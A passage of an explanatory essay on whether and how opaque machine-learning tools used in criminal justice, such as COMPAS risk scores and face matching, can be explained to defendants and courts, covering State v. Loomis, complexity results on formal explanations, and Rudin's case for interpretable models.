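# Explaining the decisions of opaque machine-learning systems in criminal justice

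## Learned models in criminal cases and what counts as explaining a decision

Explaining a machine-learning decision in criminal justice means saying why a program produced a certain output about a person and why an official acted on it. Police, courts and prisons use such programs to estimate whether someone will reoffend, match faces and review documents. Some are short sums that a clerk could check, while others are neural networks, whose steps from input to output people cannot follow as a series of reasons. A criminal court must give reasons when it takes away a person's liberty, so lawyers and computer scientists disagree about which programs belong in a criminal case and what the accused should be told about them.

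### What a learned model is

A learned model is a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs is derived from past data rather than written by a person. Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, contrast machine learning with older statistics, in which a researcher starts from a hypothesis (such as that smoking is associated with lung cancer), gathers data suited to testing it and interprets the result. In machine learning, a computer searches large datasets for correlations and keeps those that predict well, whether or not anyone knows why they hold. Yeung and Harkens consider this dangerous when the output affects how the state treats an individual.

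A small example comes from COMPAS, a family of tools that the US company Northpointe (now Equivant) sells to courts and corrections departments. These are risk assessment tools, meaning instruments that score how likely a person is to be rearrested or to miss court. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) sets out how Northpointe built the one for decisions about release before trial. Its researchers took the records of 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, all of whom had gone free at some point before trial, and looked at who then missed a court date or picked up a new felony arrest. Defendants who stayed in jail are absent from the data, since nobody could observe what they would have done outside. From 38 candidate facts about each person the researchers arrived at a short list, and a fitting procedure gave each item on it a weight. The version on the factsheet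 has eight items:

raw score = a + w₁ (pending charges) + w₂ (type of current offence) + w₃ (past jail sentences) + w₄ (missed court dates) + w₅ (arrests while on release) + w₆ (history of drug abuse) + w₇ (time in the community) + w₈ (employment)

Here *a* is a constant and each *w* is a weight. The software converts the total into a score from one to ten, then labels that score "low", "medium" or "high".

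That is a regression, and many risk assessment tools are regressions of this sort or simpler. An earlier generation added up points for items such as criminal history. Professionals settled the weights by consensus, as Blomberg and colleagues (2010) describe in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, so these scales are not learned models. Northpointe designed a seven-item, unweighted replacement for the pretrial tool in California so that a defence lawyer could add up the score on paper.

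An interpretable model is small and simple enough for a person to work through in full. An opaque model is one that people cannot follow from input to output, because it is secret, too complex, or both. Neural networks are the standard example of a model that is too complex. They are learned models made of layers of simple units connected by numerical weights, often many millions of them.

### Where the models enter a case

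Police may use a learned model before there is any suspect. Yeung and Harkens list live face recognition and programs that forecast crime "hotspots" among the tools police forces use. Investigators also use face matching after a crime, to compare a picture of an unknown person with a database of photographs. The software is typically a neural network that converts each face into a long list of numbers and ranks the stored photographs by how close their numbers are to those of the picture. The investigator gets a list of candidates, but none of the numbers used to rank them corresponds to an observation such as a matching scar or jaw.

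Once a person has been charged, the main tools are risk scores. Officials in Broward County, Florida, have used them in setting bond. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that judges in nine US states, including Wisconsin, were receiving such scores at sentencing. Parole is the oldest use of statistical scoring, which dates to the late 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied which prisoners in Illinois succeeded or failed on parole.

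Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, are a more recent addition. In November 2026, the Center for Justice Innovation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Justice System* listed summaries of court documents and therapy bots on prison tablets, alongside face recognition, as signs that AI had quickly spread to almost every stage of the system. Neural networks in criminal justice therefore mainly process images and text, while the scoring tools used in bail, sentencing and parole decisions tend to be older and much simpler.

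People who argue about "AI in court" often conflate different kinds of system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides government systems into five classes: hand-coded rules, "glass-box" learned models, "black-box" learned models, general-purpose models and agents. It criticizes researchers for motivating a study with one class and then examining another, for instance by opening with the dangers of black-box risk scoring and then studying a rule-based eligibility calculator. It is easy to make the same mistake with COMPAS, the standard example in writing about black boxes in criminal justice. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) points out that COMPAS is not a modern machine-learning method.

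### Three kinds of opacity

COMPAS is still opaque. In the 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'*, Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people fail to understand what a program does with their data. A company or a state may keep the workings secret. The people concerned may lack the technical skill to read code or statistics. Or the model may combine so many quantities at once, in whatever way best fits the data, that its steps don't correspond to concepts people reason with. Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy, and training or a hired expert helps with the lack of skill. Neither does much about the third problem, because even publishing every weight of a neural network explains very little.

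COMPAS is hard to explain mostly because of secrecy. Northpointe's documentation gives the general form of its score for violent recidivism. Recidivism is a return to offending, usually measured by a new arrest or conviction within a set time. The score is a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest, history of violence, problems with work and education, and history of noncompliance. The last three are subscales built from a questionnaire. Being older, or older at first arrest, lowers the score. Northpointe does not publish the weights.

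Rudin and colleagues tried to recover part of the formula from outside. According to the documentation, only the two ages can lower a score. At any given age, the lowest scores should therefore belong to people with no earlier record and show the effect of age alone. If age worked as Northpointe described, these scores plotted against age would form a straight line, but in the Broward County data they formed a curve. On the general recidivism score, each extra year lowered the raw total by about 0.056 for people under 33, but only about 0.021 for people over 50. Rudin and colleagues call their reconstruction a conjecture because only the maker can check it.

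In the best-known dispute about COMPAS, Angwin and colleagues obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County and reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants as future offenders at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the conclusion of racial bias and alleges statistical errors. ProPublica had also reported that black defendants scored higher after allowing for criminal history, age and sex. Rudin and colleagues think that result does not hold, because the calculation assumed that scores change linearly with age. If the formula had been public, the two sides could at least have settled that point.

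Secrecy affects evidence of guilt as well as risk scores. Katyal (2019) writes in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that courts all too often refuse to give defendants the source code of software that produced the evidence against them.

### *State v. Loomis*

The best-known ruling on a secret score is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had charged Loomis with five counts over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, saying he was the driver. Loomis said he had driven the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the lesser counts, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, prosecutors dismissed the other three counts but had them "read in", which let the judge consider them when choosing a sentence within the maximum of seventeen and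 a half years for the two convictions.

Before sentencing, a corrections officer prepared a presentence report, the background file that a judge reads, and attached a COMPAS assessment. The assessment used a bar chart to rate pretrial risk, general recidivism and violent recidivism, each on a scale of one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The report also included the corrections department's warning against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as a factor in the sentence. The judge then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision) and the risk assessment, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five of extended supervision.

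Loomis asked for a new hearing on the ground of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He argued that a defendant has a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not test the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret. He also argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, whereas COMPAS compares a person with a group, and that the tool took account of his sex. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not even know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The trial judge denied the motion and said that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

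In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Loomis's argument about secrecy had relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin justices found the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. It listed his answers to 21 questions, including that he had twelve earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any that were wrong. He could also have used other facts to argue that the scores were mistaken.

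That reply addresses the inputs but not the weights. The court accepted that Loomis could not see how COMPAS turned the answers into the risk scores shown as bars. As a result, neither side could prove its account of how the tool used sex. Loomis contended that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state contended that it scored men and women alike and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The court held that taking sex into account promoted accuracy, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

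On individual sentencing, the justices agreed that a score would raise due process problems if it determined the outcome. As one piece of information among others, they thought, it could help a judge. They therefore restricted its use. A judge may consider COMPAS in diverting low-risk offenders from prison, in assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision, and in setting the terms of that supervision. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on supervision either. The judge must also state other factors that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must list these limits and should add five cautions:

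- The maker has invoked its proprietary rights to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and arrives at scores.
- Because the scores rest on group data, they can pick out a high-risk group but not a high-risk person.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS puts too many minority offenders in the higher-risk bands.
- The comparison sample is national, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and any such tool needs constant monitoring as populations change.
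- Northpointe built COMPAS for corrections departments, to guide treatment, supervision and parole, and did not develop it for sentencing.

Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack clarified that a court may *consider* COMPAS but may not *rely* on it. Justice Abrahamson was more concerned about the court's own understanding of the tool. At oral argument the justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers, yet the court had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. "The court needed all the help it could get," Abrahamson wrote. She was acknowledging that a supreme court had the lack of technical skill that Burrell describes.

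An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), doubted that the cautions would have much effect. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" is not told how serious the questions are, and so cannot tell how far to discount the score. The comment proposed stricter measures, such as excluding tools whose methods are secret.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017. The case settled less than its fame suggests, because the state supreme court never had to rule on a sentence that depended on a secret score. The trial judge had said the score did not change the sentence, so the court could find that it carried "little or no weight".

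### Four things people call an explanation

If Loomis had asked the court to explain his score and his sentence, he could have meant several things. Writers on the subject switch between these meanings without saying so.

He might have wanted someone to trace the computation step by step from his answers to the final score. For COMPAS, this would be tedious but feasible. According to the table of subscales in Rudin and colleagues, the violence score uses 26 questionnaire items and two ages, so anyone with the weights could calculate it by hand. A printout of every multiplication in a face-matching network would be just as complete, but it would not help the reader understand the result.

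Loomis might instead have wanted to know which factors mattered. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the risk scores depend largely on criminal history. That describes the tool in general but doesn't give the weight of any fact in Loomis's own case. It may also be misleading, since Rudin and colleagues found many people in Broward County with long criminal histories and low scores, although they could not tell whether errors in the data were to blame. For opaque models, researchers have built separate methods that produce a list of factors after the fact. Such a list is usually called a post hoc explanation.

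A lawyer would more likely understand a request to explain a decision as a request for its legal justification. In Wisconsin, the main considerations at sentencing are the gravity of the offence, the character of the offender and the need to protect the public. Even an exact account of how a risk score was produced does not justify a sentence in these terms. The Wisconsin court observed that a forecast of future crime is a poor guide to the length of a sentence because punishment also serves retribution and deterrence.

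Last, Loomis might have wanted grounds to contest the decision, meaning something he could check and that might change the result if corrected, such as another person's arrest on his record. Rudin and colleagues cite documented cases in which errors in people's criminal records gave them wrong COMPAS scores, and they had no way to fix the problem after the decision. The 21 questions and answers gave Loomis grounds to contest the inputs but not the weights.

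Explaining a score and justifying a sentence are separate tasks, and either can be done without the other. The trial judge could justify the sentence without knowing how COMPAS worked. Anyone can trace the sum in a published seven-item tally, see which factors mattered and spot a mistake, but the tally provides no legal reason for sending a person to prison.

### What a judge owes

Account-giving means stating the reasons for a decision to the people it affects, who can question and contest them. It consists of a legal justification and grounds for contesting the decision. The duty includes tracing a program's computation or naming its factors only to the extent that the judge's reasons rely on the program's output. The parties in *Loomis* disputed the extent of that reliance.

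Settled Wisconsin law requires judges to explain their sentences. They must say which factors counted and how those factors affected the result, and failing to explain their reasoning is an error that a higher court can correct. Justice Abrahamson supported the requirement on practical grounds, saying that a record of reasons gives an appeal court something to review and gives the defendant, the state and the public an explanation they can follow. She would have gone further than the majority and required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses.

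Yeung and Harkens offer a deeper reason. Doctors and structural engineers get their authority mainly from expertise, so it is natural to judge them by whether patients recover and bridges stand. Police officers and judges hold coercive power that the law gives them on behalf of the public, and constitutional constraints exist to check its abuse. On this argument, a judge with a good record of correct predictions would still have to give reasons. Rystrøm and colleagues add that public action needs a responsible actor who can answer for it. COMPAS cannot be that actor, and Northpointe is not an obvious candidate because it did not pass the sentence.

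Five views dominate the debate over what to do with opaque models in criminal cases. The first is that some learned models work in ways no human could comprehend, however much their makers disclosed. The second is that criminal cases should use only interpretable models, so that anyone affected can check the whole calculation. The third is that post hoc methods can explain an opaque model well enough from outside. The fourth is that a court most needs to know how often a system is right under proper testing, and that an explanation matters less. The fifth is that opaque systems should be used only for advice, as one input to a decision that a person makes and answers for.

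## The view that some models are beyond human comprehension

The first of the five views is mainly about neural networks. The mildest version is that these networks are too large for a person to work through. The boldest is that some of their decisions have no explanation that is both fully accurate and understandable. Both claims are easier to judge after following a very small network from start to finish.

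### A network small enough to follow

Suppose a risk assessment tool uses only two facts about a defendant: *a*, which is 1 for a person under 25 and 0 for anyone older, and *p*, the number of prior arrests. The network first works out two intermediate quantities, which engineers call hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, p + 2a − 2)

h₂ = max(0, p − 2a − 1)

It then combines them and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1:

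z = h₁ − 0.5h₂ − 1

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The tool prints "high risk" if the result is above 0.6. The instruction max(0, …) turns any negative number into zero. Without it, z would reduce to 0.5p + 3a − 2.5, a plain weighted sum like the COMPAS pretrial formula.

For a 22-year-old with two prior arrests, a = 1 and p = 2, so h₁ = 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. The sum for h₂ is −1, so h₂ = 0. Then z = 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, the risk is 0.73 and the label is "high risk".

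Anyone with a calculator can trace those steps, but neither hidden unit is a reason that a court would recognise. For people under 25, h₁ is the number of prior arrests, and for older people it is the number after the second. h₂, which lowers the score, is the number of arrests after the third for people under 25 and after the first for older people. A judge can cite a defendant's youth or criminal record, but no sentencing law includes arrests after the first, weighted at minus one half, as a consideration.

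Since there are only two inputs, a short table covers most of what the network does:

| Prior arrests | Risk if under 25 | Risk if 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.62 |

The table shows that the label follows a simple rule. A person is "high risk" if they are under 25 with at least two prior arrests, or 25 or older with at least six. The table also shows that a 40-year-old with two arrests scores lower than a 40-year-old with none. Someone writing a scoring rule by hand would be unlikely to choose that, and it is hard to spot in the formulas.

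In a real network, nobody chooses the numbers. Training starts from random weights and corrects them against past cases. Suppose the 22-year-old had no new arrest, so that 0.73 was too high. The training program calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and shifts that weight slightly. With a common measure of error and a step size of 0.1, the multiplier on h₁ would drop from 1 to about 0.85, while the multiplier on h₂ would stay the same because h₂ was zero for this person. The program then moves on to the next few cases, starting from the adjusted weights, so the order of the cases affects the final result.

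Large networks do this with millions or billions of weights, and most of their units receive numbers from other hidden units rather than facts such as age. Some researchers argue that networks store concepts in superposition, meaning that each concept is spread over many units and each unit helps represent many concepts. If so, examining one unit at a time, as one can with h₁, will not reveal much.

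### Size and unfamiliar categories

The simplest argument for this view is that a person doing one multiplication a second, without sleep, would need almost 32 years to work through a billion weights for a single defendant. The argument is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether neural networks are hard to understand because of their size or because of something more fundamental about how they work.

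*On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts cannot say why it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque when they cannot say how the training data produced its weights. The paper then considers five properties that writers have blamed for opacity: size, the use of continuous numbers, nonlinearity (from functions such as max(0, x)), hidden units with no assigned meaning, and training on small batches of data whose order affects the result.

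Søgaard tests each of these properties by adding it to a model that people already regard as transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. A small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then questions, is nonlinear, so nonlinearity is not enough to cause opacity. Continuous numbers are not enough either, because a small naive Bayes classifier, which combines a few simple probabilities, uses them. But no one could follow a decision tree with a million nested questions. Søgaard concludes that size is enough to cause inference-opacity, that order-dependent training is enough to cause training-opacity, and that the other three properties cause neither.

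These verdicts are Søgaard's judgments about what people can follow, not results from tests on readers. The toy network fits them, because one sentence describes its labels even though it has continuous numbers, bends and unnamed hidden units. If Søgaard is right, opacity is a matter of degree and not peculiar to neural networks. A risk tool with eight inputs and a handful of hidden units might be easier to follow than a very long list of if-then rules.

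A stronger argument is that a network's categories need not match human ones. The writer David Weinberger argued in *Wired* in 2017 that justification by computer is not like human justification at all, calling it "alien." Søgaard replies that science uses many quantities nobody can observe directly, and that people routinely combine several variables into one. For example, mass is the product of volume and density, and momentum is the product of mass and velocity. A hidden unit that combines two inputs is no more mysterious. It becomes hard to understand when it combines thousands, which is again a matter of size.

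That works as a reply about comprehension. Unlike a physicist, who may adopt any new quantity that proves useful, a judge may not adopt h₂ as a ground for prison, but that is a separate question of legal justification.

### The claim that some decisions have no explanation

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) presents the boldest version of this view in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*. He defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". The related idea of incomprehensibility is that, for certain decisions, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation.

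Yampolskiy's main example is a bank's neural network that uses a hundred facts about each loan applicant. A complete explanation would list all the facts and weights, and would be useless to the applicant. The bank could instead name the one or two most important facts. That explanation would be understandable but inaccurate, because the others also contributed, and a decision based only on the top one or two might have been different.

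Yampolskiy supports the general claim with an argument from data compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the model while keeping everything relevant to the decision, so it is a kind of lossless compression. No method can shorten every sequence of a given length without losing information, because there are fewer short sequences than long ones. Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions cannot be usefully explained.

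The counting is correct, but it shows only that some sequences are incompressible, not that any particular network is. Training fits a network to regularities in data, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible. The toy network's labels compress into a sentence without loss. For large networks, the evidence is less encouraging. Søgaard notes that engineers can sometimes delete 19 out of every 20 weights with only a small drop in performance. That still leaves 50,000 weights out of a million, and the smaller network only approximates the original.

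A separate argument relies on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements about the natural numbers have no proof within a given formal system. Yampolskiy treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as their proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. He adds that the mapping may not preserve the meaning of the decision, which is a large concession. The statement that a network outputs 0.73 for a given defendant can always be proved by doing the arithmetic, but the statement that the decision was *correct* might have no proof. A chess program can justify giving up its queen by showing a forced checkmate. A forecast that someone will be rearrested can't be proved in this way, and no court expects it to be.

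The paper is also mainly about superintelligence rather than the tools courts use. Yampolskiy concentrates on systems far beyond any human mind, acting in new and unrestricted domains. He accepts that simple systems in restricted domains, such as a program for noughts and crosses, are explainable, and he describes a spectrum between the two. A pretrial tool with eight inputs is near the simple end.

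The loan example still needs an answer because it concerns an ordinary network. Yampolskiy considers only two options, a full explanation or a misleading summary. But if the bank could show that two of the applicant's facts guaranteed a refusal whatever the other 98 were, that explanation would be short and exactly true. Whether anyone can find such explanations for a neural network is a mathematical question, and researchers have made a good deal of progress on it.

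### How hard it is to find an exact explanation

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared kinds of model by how much work a computer must do to answer questions about one decision. Their results for weighted sums, decision trees and neural networks are as follows:

| Question about one decision | Weighted sum | Decision tree | Neural network |
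|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the output? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these facts settle the output by themselves? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles the output? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With these facts fixed, how many possible inputs get a "yes"? | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete |

"Fast" means that the number of steps grows no quicker than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but nobody knows a fast way to find one, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly confirm a counterexample, but finding one may take a very long time. #P covers problems that ask how many valid answers an NP problem has. Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP, since even checking a proposed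 answer can be as hard as the problems in the second row.

The smallest set of facts that settles the output is easy to find for a weighted sum, because each fact changes the score by a fixed amount. A program ranks the facts by how strongly they push the score towards that output and takes them from the top until the output is settled. In a network, the effect of one fact depends on the others. Being under 25 adds nothing to the toy score of someone with no arrests, but adds 0.55 for someone with two. The arrests alone settle the label for a 22-year-old with six arrests, but neither age nor arrests alone would settle it for a 22-year-old with two.

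These results apply to models whose inputs are all yes-or-no facts, so an arrest count would have to become a series of items such as "at least two arrests". A set of facts counts as settling the output only if *every* combination of the remaining facts leaves it unchanged, including combinations that no real person has. The results also describe the worst case as models grow, and they depend on the standard belief that these classes of problem differ in difficulty. Northpointe began with 38 candidate facts for its pretrial tool. If each were a yes-or-no item, there would be about 275 billion combinations, and a computer could run a small network on all of them. With a thousand inputs, no computer could do this. Barceló and colleagues say that a worst-case analysis is too coarse to show how hard a model is to interpret in practice, and they do not offer their measure as the definitive notion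 of interpretability.

Finding a small set of facts that settles a neural network's decision in a single case remains hard even when the facts need only settle it with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent, rather than with certainty. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) measures that probability against a fixed dataset of real cases. It shows that, unless P = NP, no fast method can find even a set from which nothing more could be removed. Nor can a fast method guarantee a set within any fixed factor of the smallest one's size, even if the dataset contains just one case.

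Learning another fact can make the actual output look *less* likely. Suppose the toy network labels 40 of 100 defendants "high risk". Ten of the 100 have exactly two prior arrests, and of those ten, only the two under 25 are labelled "high risk". Before anything is known about the 22-year-old, the chance of a "high risk" label is 40 per cent. Learning about the two arrests lowers it to 20 per cent, and learning the age as well raises it to 100. A search that drops one fact at a time can therefore stop at a long list when a shorter one would do.

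When Bassan and colleagues average over all the cases in the dataset, this reversal disappears, and the simple search works quickly for any model that itself runs quickly, including neural networks. It is therefore feasible to find a set of inputs that accounts for most of a network's behaviour overall, but much harder to do the same for one person's result, which makes the method more useful to a regulator than to a defendant.

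How hard it is to find the smallest sufficient set can depend on the network's design. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each input and adds up their outputs. Earlier work had found an efficient way to get the smallest sufficient set for these models, but the models cannot represent interactions between inputs, such as arrests counting for more when the person is young. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that allowing even small groups of inputs to interact can make the problem as hard as it is for networks in general. They also found a way to avoid this difficulty when the interacting inputs form small groups that don't overlap.

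The method calculates the most that each group of features could lower the score, then adds up these amounts. Suppose a score is 3 points above the cut-off, and changes in age, employment and housing could lower it by at most 2, 1.5 and 0.5 points. Together they could lower it by 4 points and reverse the label. If age stays fixed, the other two can lower it by only 2, so fixing age is enough to guarantee the label.

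Refaeli and colleagues tried this on nine datasets, including a benchmark of COMPAS records on which the network was right about 68 per cent of the time. The smallest sufficient sets contained on average a fifth of the input facts and took 40 seconds to find. A standard search that removed facts one by one took about 22 minutes and kept almost a third of them. The guarantee is narrower than the one in Barceló and colleagues, because it covers only records within a short distance (0.1) of the real one. It would not hold if a defendant's file contained a large mistake in one of the omitted facts. Still, it is an exact statement about a neural network's decision.

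Another limit comes from information rather than computing time. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler model *g* that imitates the original model *f*. The complexity of each model, K(f) or K(g), is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao proves that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a small constant, then *g* and *f* must disagree on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the short program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *f* could not be more complex than *g*.

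The theorem is sound but modest, because the one disagreement might concern a combination of facts that never occurs. Rao also states that, for a function with random outputs, an explanation even slightly shorter than the full list of outputs must be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is false as stated, because a list that omits only the last few outputs is shorter and almost always correct. Rao's argument does work for explanations less than about 18 per cent as long as the full list, but a trained risk model is not a random function.

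Rao concludes from the complexity result that regulators cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error in those explanations all at once. They can limit the models, tolerate some error or give up on human understanding. This conclusion follows if an explanation has to imitate the whole model, but Rao also shows that an explanation of the model near a single case can be far simpler. If the output changes only gradually with the inputs, one number describes it well enough for everyone sufficiently similar to a given defendant. However, knowing that very similar people get about the same score does little to explain the defendant's score.

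### Complete and adequate explanations

Most of these arguments are about complete explanations, but a defendant needs an adequate one. The lack of a complete explanation does not by itself show that an adequate one is also lacking.

The word "complete" makes this step look easier than it is. In *Explaining Explanations to Society*, Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019) say that a proper explanation must be both interpretable and complete, and by "complete" they mean true to the model. They also separate "inside" explanations, which help developers debug a system, from the "outside" explanations the public needs, which cover why an output happened and how it could have been different. For example, someone refused a loan might learn that an extra $1,000 a month would have secured it. If that is correct, the explanation is true to the model even though it leaves out nearly everything about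 it. Yampolskiy and Rao show at most that a short explanation must leave something out, not that it must contain something false.

For the 22-year-old in the toy example, an accurate outside explanation would be: "With one prior arrest instead of two, the score would have been 0.50 and the label would not have been 'high risk'." This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. It mentions no hidden units. If one of the two arrests belongs to somebody else, this explanation gives the defence a reason to demand a new score.

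An explanation of a single score would not help someone who wanted to challenge the rule itself. In the toy case, a 40-year-old with no record scores 0.27 while another with two arrests scores 0.18, and an explanation of either score need not mention the other. A lawyer could find that anomaly by filling in the table. In a network with a thousand inputs, such an anomaly might stay hidden even if the tool gave an accurate counterfactual to every defendant who asked. The pessimists have a point here, because explanations of single decisions can be true and sufficient to correct an error in someone's file, and still leave nobody understanding the model.

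Defenders of explanation reply that useful explanations always omit detail. Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where a half-page summary must leave out more than a full page. The aim is to keep two things small at once, the mismatch with the original and the length of the summary:

total cost = mismatch + λ × size

The number λ sets how much brevity matters. The mismatch measures lack of faithfulness, or how far an explanation departs from what the model computed. On this account, nobody should expect zero mismatch from a short explanation, and how much is acceptable depends on the use. A developer looking for bugs may accept a rough guide, but an explanation that helps to keep someone in prison should meet a stricter standard.

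Yampolskiy also discusses simplification, but does not distinguish leaving things out from lying. He observes that adults asked by a child where babies come from either give a greatly simplified account or say that a stork brings them. Only the stork story is a lie. Similarly, a bank that names two facts out of a hundred has said nothing false unless it implies that the rest made no difference.

The hardness results provide the best answer to this defence. Leaving out 98 facts is harmless if they could not have changed the outcome, but for a large, unrestricted network, checking this may be infeasible. If so, an official who offers a short explanation is guessing that the omitted facts don't matter. Adequate explanations are still possible, but whoever supplies one should have to show that the omitted facts could not have changed the outcome, and for some networks nobody will be able to show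 this.

Another reply is that the argument would also rule out human brains. Yampolskiy agrees that people are black boxes. He cites experiments in which split-brain patients made up reasons for their actions afterwards, and takes this as a sign that every sufficiently complex intelligence is unexplainable. If so, the lack of a complete explanation cannot disqualify a neural network, since human decision-makers, including judges, cannot be completely explained either.

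Søgaard goes further and argues that networks are less opaque than people. He imagines Mary, a doctor whose sleep apnoea patients all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses the condition in another man with bushy eyebrows, neither of them can be sure that his eyebrows didn't influence her. There is no readable record of what her brain did, and she may have forgotten the patients who led her to make the association. An engineer can print every step of a network's calculation and, by planning ahead, keep its whole training history. However, this comparison concerns access to the steps, not understanding of them. Søgaard also accepts that there may be other reasons to prefer people, such as their different legal status.

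Face matching is a harder case than risk scoring. The formal results produce useful explanations only if the inputs mean something to people, as age and arrests do, but a face-matching network starts from pixels. A program might prove that 400 particular pixels settle a match, but that statement, though short and exact, would not help a defence lawyer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to identify the computations inside neural networks, are looking for more meaningful units to report. As Yampolskiy points out, most people cannot explain how they recognise a face either, yet courts hear eyewitnesses. Lawyers ask how far away the witness stood, how good the light was and how long the encounter lasted. The answers do not explain the recognition, but they help a jury decide how far to trust it.

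## The view that only interpretable models belong in criminal cases

One plain sentence was enough to state the toy network's labels, and a court that had this sentence would not need the network. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) extends this point to a general policy in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that when someone's liberty is at stake, developers should fit a model that people can read instead of building an opaque one and then explaining it.

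### Why Rudin rejects post hoc explanations

Rudin is mainly concerned with the most common kind of post hoc explanation, a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation matched the original for every possible person, the court could use the imitation and discard the original. If the court still needs the original, the imitation must disagree with it for some people. If the two agree on 90 per cent of defendants, then for the other 10 per cent the explanation describes a decision that the model did not make. Rudin concludes that people who cannot tell when the explanation is wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

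The premise is sound for imitations of a whole model, as Rao's theorem also implies. The conclusion is less secure, because anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree about a particular defendant. But this check can't reveal whether they agree for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, without using race. Both correlate with race in US data, so an imitation could make nearly the same predictions with a rule that people will be arrested because they are black. A judge who compared the outputs would find few discrepancies and would wrongly believe that the original model uses race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it inferred from its own fitted model that COMPAS depended on race.

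An exact counterfactual avoids this problem, since it is true of the original model. Rudin objects that it still doesn't help a judge combine the score with facts the model doesn't use. The COMPAS recidivism scores, for instance, don't account for how serious the current crime is. Judges have to consider that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know they have to. A judge can see from a printed formula that the current crime is left out, but not from being told that one fewer arrest would have lowered the score.

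Long questionnaires also create more chances for typing errors. COMPAS takes more than 130 facts, and Rudin notes that if clerks mistype one answer in a hundred, over half of all questionnaires will contain a mistake. If errors are independent, 73 per cent of questionnaires with 130 answers would contain one, compared with 3 per cent for a model with three inputs. This overstates the difference, since no single COMPAS score uses every answer. The violence score has 28 inputs, so about a quarter of cases would contain a mistake.

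### How to build a model that fits on a card

Rudin offers no single definition of an interpretable model, because what people can follow depends on the subject. For tables of facts such as age and convictions, the usual test is how short the model is, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Researchers have focused on two short forms, rule lists and scoring systems.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Rudin prints one that a program called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced from the Broward County records:

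1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

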